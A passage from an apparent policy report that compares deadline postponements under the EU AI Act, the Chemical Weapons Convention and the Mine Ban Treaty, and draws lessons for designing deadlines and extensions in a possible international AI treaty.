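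The trigger's weakness was that nobody could plan around it. In December 2025, the law firm William Fry noted in its guide *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards would be ready or when the Commission would make its decision. It was also unclear whether the proposal would pass, so the firm advised clients to keep preparing. This was sensible, since without a new law the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards existed.

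Parliament and the Council both rejected the trigger early in the process. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March. Both positions contained fixed dates, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament voted for its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

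The final law contains no trigger. Parliament and the Council made the Commission's two outer limits the only dates, which removed any chance of an earlier start. The text does not explain this choice. Recital 40, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, comes closest by mentioning legal certainty and the need "to avoid further delays", but that passage asks the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time. The Council's presidency also praised the May deal for ensuring legal certainty, in a press release that a transatlantic chamber of commerce republished as EACCNY's *AI*. The most likely explanation is that the legislators shared the lawyers' worry about an unpredictable start date, but this is an inference.

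Readiness thus stopped being a condition for the duties and became a task for the Commission. As part of that task, the Commission must issue guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. If the Commission misses these dates, companies must still comply on time unless the legislature acts again.

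The Commission had published no impact assessment, because it said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The choice between a trigger and a fixed date was surely such an option, since Parliament and the Council both disagreed with the Commission about it. An assessment could have estimated how soon the standards would be ready, and so how much protection people would lose if the duties always started on the latest date.

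The EU's legislators chose fixed dates for their certainty, accepting the low accuracy that Finke saw in them. In a treaty between rivals, a state could also exploit a readiness trigger to gain time. For example, if the MIRI draft's 120 days for registering chips began only once the parties had settled what counts as an AI chip, a state could prolong the technical talks. Companies subject to the EU's rules could have stalled in a similar way, because their experts help to write the standards. An outer limit like the Commission's would cap the time a state could gain by stalling. The parties to an AI treaty would also need to decide who declares readiness, because the United States and China would be unlikely to leave that to one body as independent of them as the Commission is of companies.

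### Duties that kept their dates

The legislature postponed only some of the Act's obligations. The bans on certain practices and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes. Banks, for example, gained more time for high-risk systems, but from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

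Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, must document their models, and providers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. These duties are the closest the Act comes to limiting AI capabilities, but a company that fulfils them may train a model of any size. The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

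Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The Commission wanted to give providers until 2 February 2027 to do this for systems already on sale, but the legislators gave them only until 2 December 2026. A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect the same day.

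The new ban shows how amending a law to change a date can lead to other changes. The same regulation weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now requires only that they take measures to support such understanding. It largely moved AI in machinery out of the Act and into the law on machine safety. It also gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties. Some of these changes eased the rules and others tightened them, so legislators could trade one for another. A state that sought a later date by amending an AI treaty would have to expect similar bargaining, perhaps over limits it was already meeting.

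### The arguments over delay

In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the aim was to have standards and guidelines in place before the high-risk rules applied. She added that "this is not about backing down from the rules". If the duties had begun in August 2026 without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. National regulators might also have interpreted the requirements differently from one another. The Commission estimated that its whole package, which included the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

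Harmonised standards are voluntary, which weakens the argument for postponing obligations when they are late. A company can comply without them by showing that its system meets the requirements in the Act itself, although this costs more and leaves it less sure of the result. The delay was a more serious problem for providers of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Such a provider may check its own product if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications. Where neither exists, it must go to an independent assessment body, and member states had been slow to designate those bodies. It might therefore have been unable to sell its system lawfully, despite its efforts to comply.

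The duties on general-purpose models began without any harmonised standards. EPRS noted that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and had directed companies to a code of practice instead. The code came out in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties started, and following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. So late standards did not force a postponement. But only a small number of mostly large companies build general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The high-risk rules reach many small firms and depend on regulators in every member state, so a hurried substitute for standards would probably have worked less well there.

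Delay mainly harms the people the rules are meant to protect. The campaign group Finance Watch warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might never learn of it or have any recourse, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The same article reported that 127 civil society groups and trade unions had called on the Commission to abandon its plans.

Delay also exempts some systems permanently. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and companies may keep selling new units of the same model. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The cut-off moved with the duties, so providers of stand-alone systems gained 16 more months to launch products that may never have to meet the requirements. If an AI treaty let states keep existing models,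 as the MIRI draft does, and its training limits started late, developers would have a similar incentive to finish their largest runs before the new date.

Every company received the extra time without having to show that it needed it or had made any progress. A provider that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 got the same new deadline as a competitor that had done nothing. The provider's work will still be useful in 2027, but it paid earlier and may have to adapt to standards that were not available when it began. Such a company has less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

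The postponement may also encourage companies to lobby for another. TRT World cited media reports that large American and European technology firms had pressed the EU to ease the rules. This lobbying may not have caused the delay, since the standards were in fact missing. Most were still missing in October 2026, so companies could make the same case again. The first postponement took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the duties on stand-alone systems begin.

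## Chemical weapons: an outer limit that the largest possessors missed

The EU could postpone its high-risk duties if a majority of its legislators agreed. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had less freedom because the treaty set a latest possible date for destroying chemical weapons. The two states with the largest stockpiles were going to miss it. The Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members that have them to destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has a conference of all members and a 41-member Executive Council.

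### The schedule and the request procedure

The Verification Annex of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* set staged deadlines for destroying Category 1 weapons, which include mustard agent and nerve agents such as sarin. Possessors had to destroy 1 per cent within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten, by 29 April 2007. They had five years to destroy less dangerous chemicals and unfilled shells, in equal annual amounts.

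Every state that joined within the ten years had the same final date, so Libya, which joined in early 2004, had little more than three years to meet it. A state that joins after the ten years must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order that the Executive Council decides.

A possessor that expected to miss an intermediate deadline had to request an extension at least 180 days in advance and explain how it would meet the next deadline. The extension did not change the next target, so a state given an extra year to destroy its first 20 per cent still had to reach 45 per cent on the original date unless it applied again. That date was April 2004, but the United States reached 45 per cent in 2007 and Russia at the end of 2009. Other members therefore had years of warning that both were far behind.

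A state that needed more time to finish had to follow a longer procedure:

1. It applied to the Executive Council no later than nine years after entry into force, by 29 April 2006. The application had to specify the length of the extension, explain the reasons in detail and include a destruction plan for the whole remaining period.
2. The Council made a recommendation and set conditions, which could include extra verification and specific steps to fix problems in the state's programme.
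3. The conference decided at its next session. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary", and none could go beyond 15 years from entry into force, or 29 April 2012.
4. During the extension, the state reported to the Council at least every 90 days and continued to submit annual plans and reports. Any other member could ask to see the information.

The annex did not specify what would happen if a state still had weapons after 15 years. One participant in the last stage of the negotiations recalled no discussion of a non-compliance procedure, and suggested that negotiators may have thought the extension clause was enough. This account appears in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2014).

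### The extensions of December 2006

In December 2006 the conference set later deadlines for the United States, Russia, India, South Korea and Libya. Libya's new date was the end of 2010, and the conference extended it again in 2009 and 2011. The stocks and deadlines below come mainly from *The OPCW's Arrangements*:

| State | Declared stock (tons, approximate) | Extended deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
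| Albania | 16 | None requested | July 2007 |
| South Korea | 2,000 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | 2,000 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | 1,400 | 29 April 2012 | By January 2018 |
| Russia | 40,000 | 29 April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 | 29 April 2012 | July 2023 |

The procedure worked well for India and South Korea, which needed less than two extra years and finished before their new deadlines. South Korea did not want to acknowledge its stockpile publicly, and the OPCW's *Request by a State Party for an Extension of the Final Deadline* (2006) does not name the country. South Korea still had to report every 90 days like the others, so anonymity did not weaken the conditions. An AI treaty could offer similar discretion to a government embarrassed about being late, provided that the other parties and the inspectors received the full information.

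The conference approved an American extension in principle in October 2003 and set the date in 2006. The OPCW's *Request by the United States of America for Establishment of a Revised Date* (2006) required the same 90-day reports and annual plans, and asked the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, to report periodically on American progress.

The United States admitted when it applied that it would probably miss the new deadline too. Javits (2006), in *Statement to the Forty-Fifth Session of OPCW Exec*, told the Council that his government was requesting April 2012 because it was the latest date the Convention allowed, but that its best projections put completion later. In its written request, the United States suggested that the Council might consider what to do about this closer to the deadline.

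The "minimum necessary" test made little sense for this request, because the United States needed more time than the conference could grant. A refusal would have put it in breach in 2007 instead of 2012 and would have done little to speed up its disposal plants. The outer limit was meant to prevent endless delay, but here it led the members to approve a date that the United States did not expect to meet.

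Albania never applied for an extension. It had acknowledged its 16 tons only in 2003. It told the Council two days before the April 2007 deadline that it would not finish in time, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. It finished about ten weeks late, which was technically a violation, although it might have been able to plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible event outside its control. The breakdown came too late for an extension request, because applications had closed a year earlier. A treaty that closes extension requests early also needs a way to deal with accidents in the final months.

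### Why Russia and the United States were late

By the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed about 24,000 of its 40,000 tons, or 60 per cent, and the United States about 25,000 of its 28,000, or 90 per cent. Russia had started late and was short of money, despite considerable foreign help. In 2002 the G8 countries had pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider disarmament programme that included Russia's chemical weapons.

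The United States had spent an estimated $23.7 billion on destroying its chemical weapons by November 2011 (Mikulak, 2011, *Address to the Sixteenth Conference of the States Parties*). Its main difficulties were technical problems and the safety and environmental concerns of state authorities and nearby residents. Opposition to incineration led Congress to require the army to consider other methods. In late 2011, contractors were still building the plants for the last two stockpiles, in Colorado and Kentucky.

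Mikulak also told the conference that the United States had met the 1, 20 and 45 per cent milestones, the last with an extension. The percentages applied to the whole national stockpile, so a country could destroy 89 per cent of its weapons before two of its sites had working plants. If an AI treaty required states to register 90 per cent of their computing capacity by an intermediate deadline, a few very large data centres could account for most of it, and a government could meet the target before it had done much to trace its small clusters.

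### The legal options in 2011

Members spent about two years discussing how to handle the missed deadline. They could have tried to move the outer limit through the Convention's simplified procedure for changing administrative and technical provisions in its annexes, which works much like an adjustment. If the Council recommends a change and no member objects, it takes effect for everyone 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of its approval. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

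But a 15-year limit on keeping chemical weapons was hardly a technical detail. The ten-year deadline appears in Article IV of the Convention, which the simplified procedure cannot change. Any member can defeat an amendment to an article by voting against it at the amendment conference, so Iran alone could have blocked one. In 2010 the Conference of the States Parties had also warned against any step that would lead to rewriting or reinterpreting the Convention.

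Another option was sanctions under Article XII. If a state does not comply with a Council request to correct its conduct within a set time, the conference may restrict or suspend its rights under the Convention. In more serious cases, the conference may recommend collective measures or refer the matter to the United Nations. The Council did not consider this option viable. It had made no such request to the late states, which were already spending heavily on destruction, and the United States and Russia could each have vetoed action by the UN Security Council.

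The members instead relied on Article VIII, which lets the conference take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope. The conference had interpreted this power broadly in 2002, when it used Article VIII to dismiss the Director-General, José Bustani, although the Convention did not expressly authorise this. An international tribunal set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not had a fair procedure, but it accepted that the conference had broad powers. A decision under this article could add duties for the late states but could not change the deadline they had missed.

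### What decision C-16/DEC.11 required

The conference adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) on 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline. Decision C-16/DEC.11, as its official number runs, confirmed that no further extension was possible. If Libya, Russia or the United States still had weapons after April 2012, it had to finish destroying them "in the shortest time possible" and accept the following measures:

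- A national completion date. Each state had to submit a detailed plan to the Council session held immediately after the deadline, with annual quantities for each existing plant and a date for finishing.
- Regular reports. Each state had to report and give a closed briefing at every regular Council session, explaining its progress and what it was doing to overcome problems.
- Independent figures. The Director-General had to submit a separate report to each of these sessions, based on what the OPCW's inspectors had found at the destruction plants.
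- Reviews by all the members. The conference would examine progress every year, and the Convention's periodic review conferences would examine it in more depth.
- Visits. The Council's chairperson, the Director-General and a delegation would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years, and Libya every two years. They would see destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

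These terms put the late states under closer scrutiny than the 2006 extensions had. The inspectors' separate figures were especially useful because other members did not have to rely on a government's account of its own delay. At the 2013 review conference, members discussed the three late states in a closed meeting, the first at any review conference, according to CBW Events, which reports on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy.

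The decision was much weaker on dates. Each state chose its own completion date, and the Council could only consider and "note" the plan, so it could not require an earlier date. States had to take "appropriate measures" to meet their dates, but the decision set no penalty for missing them and no new outer limit. Late states also had to keep paying for destruction and verification.

On 29 November, two days before this decision, the conference granted Libya a further extension, to April 2012, in the OPCW's *Extension of the Final Deadline for the Destruction by Libya* (2011), even though the Director-General had announced the day before that Libya would miss that date. A heating unit at Libya's disposal plant had failed in February, and the civil war and a UN embargo had then prevented repairs. The conference was voting on a request that the Council had approved in May.

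### Iran's objection

The conference normally decides by consensus, but it adopted the decision by 101 votes to one. Diplomats said that every member except Iran had accepted the text drafted by the Council's South African chairman, Peter Goosen (Horner, 2011, *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*). Mikulak told the conference that the text had "many shortcomings" but represented a "precarious balance" of interests.

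Iran objected that the text did not recognise the delay as non-compliance or report it to the United Nations. It also wanted a short, fixed period for destroying the remaining weapons and a special conference to review the decision. Its ambassador attacked the United States by name, but did not mention Russia, which had far more left to destroy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the Convention, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme.

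He was probably right about the motive, but Iran's complaint about the open-ended timetable had merit. The decision let the late states set their own dates and gave nobody the power to reject them. The last American plants were unfinished, so a very short deadline would soon have been missed too. But the members could have let the Council question the proposed dates and send back a plan that seemed too slow.

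### The dispute over violation

The decision noted that the expected delay was unrelated to the three states' commitment to disarmament, but did not address whether it would violate the treaty. In *Train Wreck*, Koplow (2012) concluded that the delay plainly violated it. He classed the American and Russian failures as a "material breach" because timely destruction was among the Convention's most fundamental requirements. He accepted that neither state had acted in bad faith and that the remaining weapons had little military value, but argued that the delay was not excused by either point, or by impossibility, changed circumstances or force majeure.

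Koplow credited American diplomats with keeping the dispute low-key by being open about the destruction programme. But he thought their success harmed the country's long-term interests, because the United States wanted other countries to comply fully with treaties. He urged it to admit the breach publicly and accept the consequences.

*The OPCW's Arrangements* presents the 2011 decision as an informal non-compliance procedure, similar to those in environmental treaties such as the ozone protocol. These procedures usually avoid accusing a state of wrongdoing, and a state can start one by reporting its own difficulties. The United States had reported such difficulties in 2006, and the decision asked for plans and progress reports without using the word "non-compliance". Unlike many environmental procedures, it did not offer the late states help, though in March 2012 the Council urged members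 to assist Libya.

The decision ruled out any extension beyond April 2012, so a state covered by that deadline was in breach if it still had weapons after it. Calling the decision a non-compliance procedure does not change this. The United States' best counterargument was that Article IV also requires members to give the highest priority to safety and the environment when destroying weapons. *The OPCW's Arrangements* considers this argument but doubts that the safety rule could override the deadline. The United States did not expressly rely on this argument in 2011, and it would not have excused Russia or Libya.

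Koplow was therefore probably right about the law, but the members had practical reasons not to declare a breach. A formal finding would have strengthened the case for other states to suspend their obligations under a treaty that nearly all of them wanted to preserve. It might also have made the late states less willing to admit visitors and report their problems. The US State Department had long maintained that the Council had no power to decide whether a member had violated the Convention, so its authority to make a finding was disputed. But members that accepted the arrangement risked losing the right to end the treaty over the delay, whereas Iran had put its objection in writing.

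### How the new dates moved

In their 2012 plans, Russia promised to finish in December 2015, Libya in December 2016 and the United States in September 2023. Russia missed its date and postponed it by several years, but finished ahead of the revised plan, on 27 September 2017. Libya destroyed its last Category 1 weapons in early 2014. Its remaining chemicals left the country by ship in August 2016, and a German plant had finished destroying them by January 2018. The United States met its planned date, destroying its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the treaty's outer limit.

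These results suggest that members can tolerate a long delay without losing the weapons ban, as long as the late states keep destroying their weapons and inspectors can measure what remains. They do not show how much the 2011 decision contributed. The United States had begun destroying its stockpile years before the Convention took effect and would probably have finished without the additional reports. Russia faced no automatic penalty for missing its date, but its government at least had to explain the delay at the regular sessions.

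### Syria's compressed timetable

Syria had to work much faster. A sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened military strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria submitted its documents for joining the Convention the same day. On 27 September, the Executive Council ordered Syria to eliminate all its chemical weapons material and equipment in the first half of 2014. The UN Security Council made the order binding that night.

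The Executive Council could set such a short deadline because Syria was joining after the Convention's ten-year period had ended. The treaty did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October, but the government had agreed to apply it provisionally. The American-Russian plan had given Syria a week to list its weapons. The Council's draft allowed another week from its decision, as The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* noted, but required detailed information about munitions.

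In November 2013 the Council added intermediate deadlines. Syria was to ship its most dangerous chemicals abroad by 31 December and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014. It missed both dates, and the first shipment left only in January. Syria blamed the dangers of moving chemicals through a civil war, while the United States accused it of stalling. The last declared chemicals left on 23 June, a week before the deadline for destroying them. An American ship finished neutralising the most dangerous ones in August, and commercial plants destroyed the remainder by January 2016.

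Syria's declared stock of about 1,300 tons was much easier to destroy than the American stockpile, because most of it was in bulk containers, while much of the American stockpile was in old rockets and shells, and because other countries provided ships and disposal plants. The threat of force evidently helped start the process but did not prevent delays of several months.

More seriously, Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after the declared stockpile had left the country. Libya's declaration had also been false. In November 2011 its new government reported chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi's government had concealed. A destruction deadline covers only the weapons that inspectors know about, and a register of AI chips would have the same weakness. A government could meet its deadline for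 every chip it had declared and still have an undeclared cluster.

The members did use the formal sanctions procedure against Syria. In July 2020 the Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and take other corrective measures. If Syria failed to do so, the Council would recommend action under Article XII, HSToday, a security news site, reported. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Only votes for and against count towards the required two-thirds majority, as The Trench explains, and the 87 votes would have fallen short if abstentions had counted. The United States and Russia had kept their voting rights despite missing a much clearer deadline, presumably because members thought that continuing to use and conceal chemical weapons was far worse than destroying them slowly.

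### Japanese weapons in China

The Convention has more flexible rules for weapons that one state abandoned in another. Japan's army left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, many of them in pits at Haerbaling in the northeast. Japan must provide the money, experts and equipment to destroy them. The ordinary ten-year deadline applies, but in exceptional circumstances the Executive Council may change it without a conference vote, and the 15-year outer limit does not apply. The request must come from the country where the weapons lie, alone or together with the country that left them.

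In 2006 China and Japan jointly obtained an extension to 29 April 2012, but they missed that date too. In 2011 the Council encouraged them to agree on a further plan, which it endorsed in February 2012. The plan aimed to finish at Haerbaling in 2022. Like the other late possessors, Japan then faced regular reviews. In October 2013, for example, the Council noted one report on progress under the 2011 decision and another on the abandoned weapons, according to an OPCW record of the session.

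Japan and China also missed the 2022 target, and a revised plan that year aimed to finish at Haerbaling in 2027. China, the country exposed to the danger, had to take part in every request for a new deadline, which gave it considerable control over each date. It has often criticised Japan for being slow but has little reason to insist on a date that excavation teams cannot meet safely. Many munitions are corroded and still buried, and people keep finding more at other sites, so the two governments cannot know how much work remains.

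## Landmines: extensions that any state may request and repeat

Governments that clear minefields often do not know how many weapons are in the ground, which is also the problem Japan and China have at Haerbaling. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, therefore lets any member that is running late ask for more time, and ask again when that time runs out. It has no outer limit on extensions, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose limit Russia and the United States missed. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999 and now binds 162 states, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). China, Russia and the United States have never joined.

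### How a state asks for more time

Article 5 requires each member to make every effort to find the places where it knows or suspects there are anti-personnel mines. It must mark and fence these places to keep civilians out, and destroy the mines as soon as possible, and no later than ten years after the treaty takes effect for that state. A state that expects to miss this deadline may request an extension of up to ten years, and may later request another.

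A government requesting an extension must state how much time it wants and why. Its explanation must cover the progress of its demining programme, the money and equipment available, and whatever is preventing it from finishing. It must also describe the humanitarian, social, economic and environmental effects of the delay. If it has had an extension before, it must report what it did with the time.

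The treaty does not specify when a request must arrive or who should examine it. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2023) explains that members settled this in 2006 and have refined the arrangements since. The committee has four member states, which serve for two years. Governments submit requests to it by 31 March, about nine months before the annual meeting of all the parties. Since 2019, members have also expected each request to include a work plan with costs for every year and a plan for teaching people in affected areas how to avoid mines. The treaty's small secretariat helps governments draft their requests.

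The committee has until mid-September to write its analysis. It often has to ask for missing information first, usually because a government did not seek help or use the standard outline. Many applicants then submit a revised request. The committee may also consult demining organisations about clearance methods and the International Committee of the Red Cross about legal questions. Campaign groups can comment when applicants present their requests, but they have no vote. In 2025, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) spoke about four requests, according to records of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention.

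The committee also contacts states that have not applied for an extension. In January 2025 it asked Croatia, Ecuador and Oman whether they would finish on time (Committee on Article 5 Implementation, 2025). Oman declared that it had finished. Croatia replied that it was on track, and had finished by June 2026, when the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid congratulated it (*Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, 2026). Ecuador applied for two more years.

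A majority of the members present and voting at the annual meeting can grant an extension. In practice they nearly always agree without a vote, and they do not appear to have refused any request outright.

Some of the governments that examine requests have minefields of their own. Colombia and Iraq sat on the committee in 2023, and Burkina Faso joined it in December 2025, at the same meeting that granted its own request. These members understand the work, but they also have an interest in lenient treatment of late states. In its 2023 review, the committee opposed adding another layer of scrutiny and warned against an "adversarial approach" or undue pressure on applicants. This approach makes it easier for a government to admit that it is late. It would be harder to defend under an AI treaty, because members would rely on the examiners to notice a rival exploiting a delay.

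### The record so far

*Article 5*, an official list from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention that predates the decisions of December 2025, shows that 63 member states had reported mined areas and 31 had finished clearing them. Of those 31, 21 finished without an extension. Forty of the 63 had received at least one extension, and only ten of those 40 had finished. Croatia has since become the eleventh. Nine other states whose original deadline was 2009 were still clearing mines at the time of the list.

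Fourteen states asked for more time in 2025, and 13 of them had received extensions before. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the parties set these deadlines:

| New deadline | States |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Tajikistan |
| 1 March 2027 | Senegal |
| 31 December 2027 | Ecuador |
| 31 December 2028 | Burkina Faso, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria |
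| 1 March 2029 | Argentina |
| 9 July 2030 | South Sudan |
| 31 December 2030 | Angola, Cambodia, Colombia, Ethiopia, Türkiye, Zimbabwe |

None of these states received more than about five years, although the treaty allows ten. Colombia, where armed groups are still laying mines, received its extension even though it does not expect to finish clearing them by 2030 for that reason. The chemical weapons rules required "the minimum necessary" extension, but the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty accepted Colombia's promise of substantial progress.

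Tajikistan and Senegal received only a year each because they had applied in October and November, too late for the committee to analyse their requests. Senegal had already obtained three extensions, all by unanimous agreement (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). The parties told both states to submit full requests by 31 March 2026, in time for the meeting scheduled for 30 November to 4 December. A refusal would have put them in breach within months, and a long extension would have rewarded them for filing late. A short extension would also suit a government that was late in registering its AI chips and did not yet know how long it needed.

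Burkina Faso, the only first-time applicant, had originally reported no mined areas but later found new ones. Under a rule members adopted in 2012, a state that discovers mines after its deadline must report them and request a new deadline. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for chips found after a government had declared its register complete.

### The Falkland Islands

Argentine forces laid thousands of mines in the Falkland Islands during the 1982 war with Britain. Afterwards British troops fenced off more than 100 minefields, and no civilian is known to have been injured in them. The United Kingdom was among the treaty's first members, so its deadline was 1 March 2009. By 2008 it had not begun to clear the islands under the treaty, although a 2007 feasibility study had found clearance difficult but possible.

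Britain asked for the full ten years. Campaigners objected that it was a rich country, had done nothing for most of the original decade, and had not offered a proper clearance plan. In November 2008 the parties granted the whole period, to March 2019, but Britain agreed to report to them in detail on its demining by 30 June 2010, including what the early work implied for the rest. Contractors began clearing the first minefields in October 2009.

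This condition probably helped, because Britain had to report on its demining within 20 months and could hardly leave the mines fenced off and uncleared. But it had also faced public criticism and might have started anyway. It cleared the islands in phases, and in 2018 obtained another five years, to March 2024. The official list gives its completion date as 14 November 2020, more than three years before the second extension was due to expire and nearly 12 years after the original deadline.

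Argentina claims the islands and has its own Article 5 deadline for them. In December 2025 it received an extension to March 2029 on the ground that it "does not exercise territorial control over the land to be demined", although Britain says no known or suspected minefields remain. Extra time will not help Argentina clear land it does not control, but the extension avoids a breach without requiring either government to give up its claim to the islands.

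### Cambodia's request in 2025

Cambodia is one of the most heavily mined countries in the treaty. Its original clearance deadline was 1 January 2010, and two extensions moved it to the end of 2025. By then Cambodia had cleared 3,300 square kilometres and destroyed more than four million mines and other explosives, according to *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges* (Hong, 2025). Cambodia asked for five more years to finish.

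A document list of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention dates Cambodia's request to 7 April 2025, a week after the filing deadline. It dates the committee's analysis to 6 November, seven weeks late, which left other governments less than a month to study it before the meeting. Thailand, which shares a mined border with Cambodia, chaired the committee and presented its analyses of the other requests, while the United Kingdom presented the one on Cambodia.

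This arrangement was sensible because Thai and Cambodian troops had fought along the border in July. Mines had also injured Thai soldiers there, and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones, which Cambodia denied. The treaty's president took up the incidents with both governments under Article 8, which covers compliance questions. The parties kept the accusation separate from the request for more time, so the extension did not settle whether Cambodia had broken the ban on using mines.

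In a decision recorded in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report*, the parties praised Cambodia's progress but noted that it had failed to meet its main commitment, to finish by the end of 2025. They called its plan workable and easy to monitor, but also ambitious, because it depended on a lot of money and on cooperation with Thailand, and because Cambodia had suspended its surveys.

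The conditions reflected these doubts. Cambodia is to submit updated work plans by 30 April 2027 and 30 April 2029, while the other applicants have to submit at most one during their extensions. Each plan should list Cambodia's known and suspected mined areas, and forecast which of them each organisation will clear every year and at what cost. Cambodia is also to report every April on 11 subjects, including the land it has released, how new surveys have changed its estimates, and any agreements with Thailand on clearing the border. If Cambodia falls behind its annual forecasts, other governments should know well before 2030.

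These conditions have little legal force. The parties wrote only that the Convention "would benefit from" the plans and reports, and set no penalty for failing to provide them. At a 2009 review conference in Cartagena, they had made a broader commitment that states with extensions would keep the promises in their requests (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2011). A state that breaks these promises can still request another extension, though it may find doing so more embarrassing.

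Hong reported that the parties backed Cambodia's request unanimously. But the final report describes every decision as unanimous except those on Cambodia and Argentina, where it records only that the parties agreed. Thailand and the United Kingdom may have been willing to let the requests pass without openly supporting them. A majority rule makes this easier, since neither could have blocked its neighbour's extension.

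### Stockpiles: four years and no extension

Article 4 of the same treaty is much stricter. Landmine Monitor (2019), the campaign's annual report, explains that a state must destroy its stockpiled mines within four years. The state cannot apply for more time. A government usually knows where its stockpile is and can calculate how long destroying it will take. It can also use those mines at short notice.

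Most members with stockpiles met the deadline, but several large holders did not. Belarus, Greece and Turkey were due to finish by 1 March 2008, and Ukraine by 1 June 2010. Turkey finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017. Belarus had more than three million mines of a Soviet type that contains a toxic liquid explosive and is dangerous to destroy. It needed help from the European Union. Ukraine had millions of the same type and did not finish before Russia's full-scale invasion.

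In December 2025 the parties again named Greece and Ukraine as non-compliant with Article 4. They asked both for a plan with dates and urged them to work faster. Greece, more than 17 years past its deadline, reported progress and gave milestones, but Ukraine did not attend.

The lack of an extension clause therefore made the legal position clearer but gave the other parties little extra power over a late state. Under both articles, they can ask for plans and reports and apply public pressure. However, a state with an Article 5 extension is complying, while Greece has been in breach since 2008. Some governments presumably finished on time to avoid being in breach, but that prospect had little effect on states with difficult stockpiles or other priorities.

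An AI treaty could draw the same distinction. It could set a fixed deadline for registering large data centres and allow extensions only for small clusters, which officials have to search for much as deminers search for mines. This would give a slow but honest government more time without delaying the declarations that its rivals care about most.

### Shorter extensions for cluster munitions

The negotiators who wrote the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 could learn from the early experience of the Mine Ban Treaty. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The Convention gives members eight years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear contaminated land. The parties can extend the stockpile deadline by up to four years, and by further periods of up to four years in exceptional circumstances. Each extension for clearance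 can last up to five years, half the maximum for landmines, but a state may renew it.

The text is also stricter about the length of extensions. A government may ask only for the number of years "strictly necessary", and must apply at least nine months before the meeting that will decide on its request. The parties may grant less time than it requested and propose benchmarks for the work. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have adopted similar practices, but the treaty does not mention shorter extensions or benchmarks.

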